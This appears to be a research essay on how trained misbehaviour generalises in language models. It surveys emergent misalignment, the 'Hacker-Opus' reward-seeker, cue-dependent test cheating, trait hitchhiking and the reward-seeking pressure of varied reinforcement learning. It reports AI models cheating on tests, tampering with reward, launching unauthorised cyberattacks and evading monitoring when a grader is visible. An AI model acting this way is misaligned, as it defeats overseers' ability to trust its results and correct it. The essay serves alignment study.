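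Even emergent misalignment depends on framing. When the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model could learn to supply it without becoming worse in general. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Those models' misbehavior spread to other subjects, but only when the trigger was present.

In a related result described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. The four-token model suggests one reason. In that model, a training step raises the score of the right token by 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If an ordinary prompt gives cheating a probability of 0.1, the score rises by 0.9. If a prompt that asks for cheating has already raised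 the probability to 0.9, the score rises by only 0.1, so training changes the model much less.

Good traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an ordinary reinforcement learning run, using realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations. When the researchers used only the health conversations, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health.

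Prompts to adopt a harmful persona also affected the new model less, and finetuning on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behavior on other subjects. The other model in the finetuning comparison had no reinforcement learning at all, so some of the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

These conversations also improved conduct in agentic tests, unlike the chat-style safety training that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. The most obvious difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had already learned to cheat and sabotage, while Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the good traits alongside everything else. Documents explaining a model's values also cut one model's misconduct as an agent from 54 to 7 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*.

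### Cheating when there is a grader

In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes bad conduct that spread widely but had clear limits. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring in simulated tests. But Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

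Astral Codex Ten reports that it was no worse than the ordinary model outside graded tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

It isn't clear why training on cheating spread to everything in one case and only to graded tasks in the other. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model that regards cheating as part of passing its training need not see itself as a villain, much as insecure code was innocent when it was written for a security class. The blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from plans that take many steps. On this view, reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but such plans do not, because a plan to fool a grader is useless without a grader. This view rests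 mostly on nostalgebraist's everyday experience with two recent models.

A cue about testing can also reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Perhaps the effect depends on what the model infers the grader wants. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

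Earlier training also influences which cues a goal attaches to. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 small agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Most learned to pursue one object and then another. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, many of them new, their choices were fairly consistent. Each agent's choices on some pairs predicted which object it preferred in 89.7 per cent of the other pairs.

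The agents generally preferred shape to colour, although both had identified the goal equally well in training. Preferences learned in the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents developed a stronger preference for that feature and learned less about the new one. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then red diamonds would have a weaker preference for diamonds than one trained on black crosses and then red diamonds. Swapping the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

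This effect is real, but it concerns the order of training stages, whereas the reversal curse concerns the order of parts within a single text. The effect may help explain why training a model to behave well from the start works better than safety training after it has learned to cheat, although small networks in mazes are very different from language models.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

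A trait can become more common in training by reward even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to accompany what the reward favours. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s record how strongly each response shows the trait, T_t the trait's average level at step t, and ω_t the factor by which a training step changes each response's probability. Then

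$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,\, s)$$

The covariance is positive if the responses that become more likely are the ones that show the trait. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and each other answer by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24 per cent. In a small simulation, the same work kept the rewards fixed and varied which responses carried the trait. The trait changed differently between runs even though the reward followed the same course, so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told the runs apart.

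Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward itself.

A simplified calculation shows the reason. Spread a total training effort K evenly over N environments. A trick that works in only one environment gains K/N there. A general strategy that works everywhere gains K, but starts at a disadvantage c because the model is less likely to try it. The general strategy ends up ahead when

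$$K - c > \frac{K}{N}$$

With K = 10 and c = 5, the trick wins 10 to 5 with one environment, and the general strategy wins 5 to 1 with ten. A more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which sufficiently varied training can still produce reward-seeking even if the developer made it much less likely at the start.

All this holds only if an update in one environment strengthens the strategy in the others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out. Otherwise the general strategy also gains only K/N in each environment and never catches up. Whether a norm learned in chats reaches an order system depends on the same kind of overlap.

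Varied training therefore favours general strategies, good or bad. It will favour a general habit of breaking the rules if most environments reward that, or a habit of reading and following the instructions if a penalty like Shen's applies everywhere. More varied training won't help a developer who wants norms to carry over unless the rewards are sound.

### Which failures resemble the reversal curse

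The order of storage can explain a failure only if training presented the parts of a norm in one order and the test required the other. In the chats, the coding tasks and the drone flights, the situation came before the action in both training and testing, so the order of storage can't explain any failures in these experiments.

Competing goals explain the rule-breaking in Shen's models better than missing knowledge does. The rules were in the prompt, the original model could usually follow them, and only the reward had changed. Hacker-Opus seems similar, since it behaved well until there was a grader to satisfy.

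Narrow data is the more likely explanation for the failures of the students trained on safe teachers. These students copied their teacher well on practised tasks, so they could produce the right kind of action, but the examples didn't show them what to do on new tasks. Inability may also have contributed to the failures in the customer software, where a model with 1 billion weights had to infer rules that its teacher could read. Putting those rules in the student's prompt would test how much inability contributed. If the student then handled new tasks safely, it had lacked the rules, and if it still failed, it had probably lacked the skill to apply them.

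The model that behaved well in chats but not in agentic tasks is the closest match to the reversal curse. In both cases, training improved the predictions it contained but barely changed others that people had expected it to improve. Both may even have the same general cause, which is too little overlap between the predictions that were trained and those that weren't. With a reversed fact, that overlap is close to zero. Between a chat and an agentic task it seems to vary a great deal, and in emergent misalignment it is large enough to connect computer code with medical advice.

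But a norm confined to chat differs in two ways from a fact that a model can't recall in reverse. An agentic task contains much of what activated the norm in chat, while a reversed question lacks the name that activated the fact. A habit can also be available outside the setting where it normally appears. Hacker-Opus, for example, misbehaved on requests it otherwise refused when it was told it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-3 who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the right name was no more likely than a random one, so there may have been no reversed fact for a cue to bring out.
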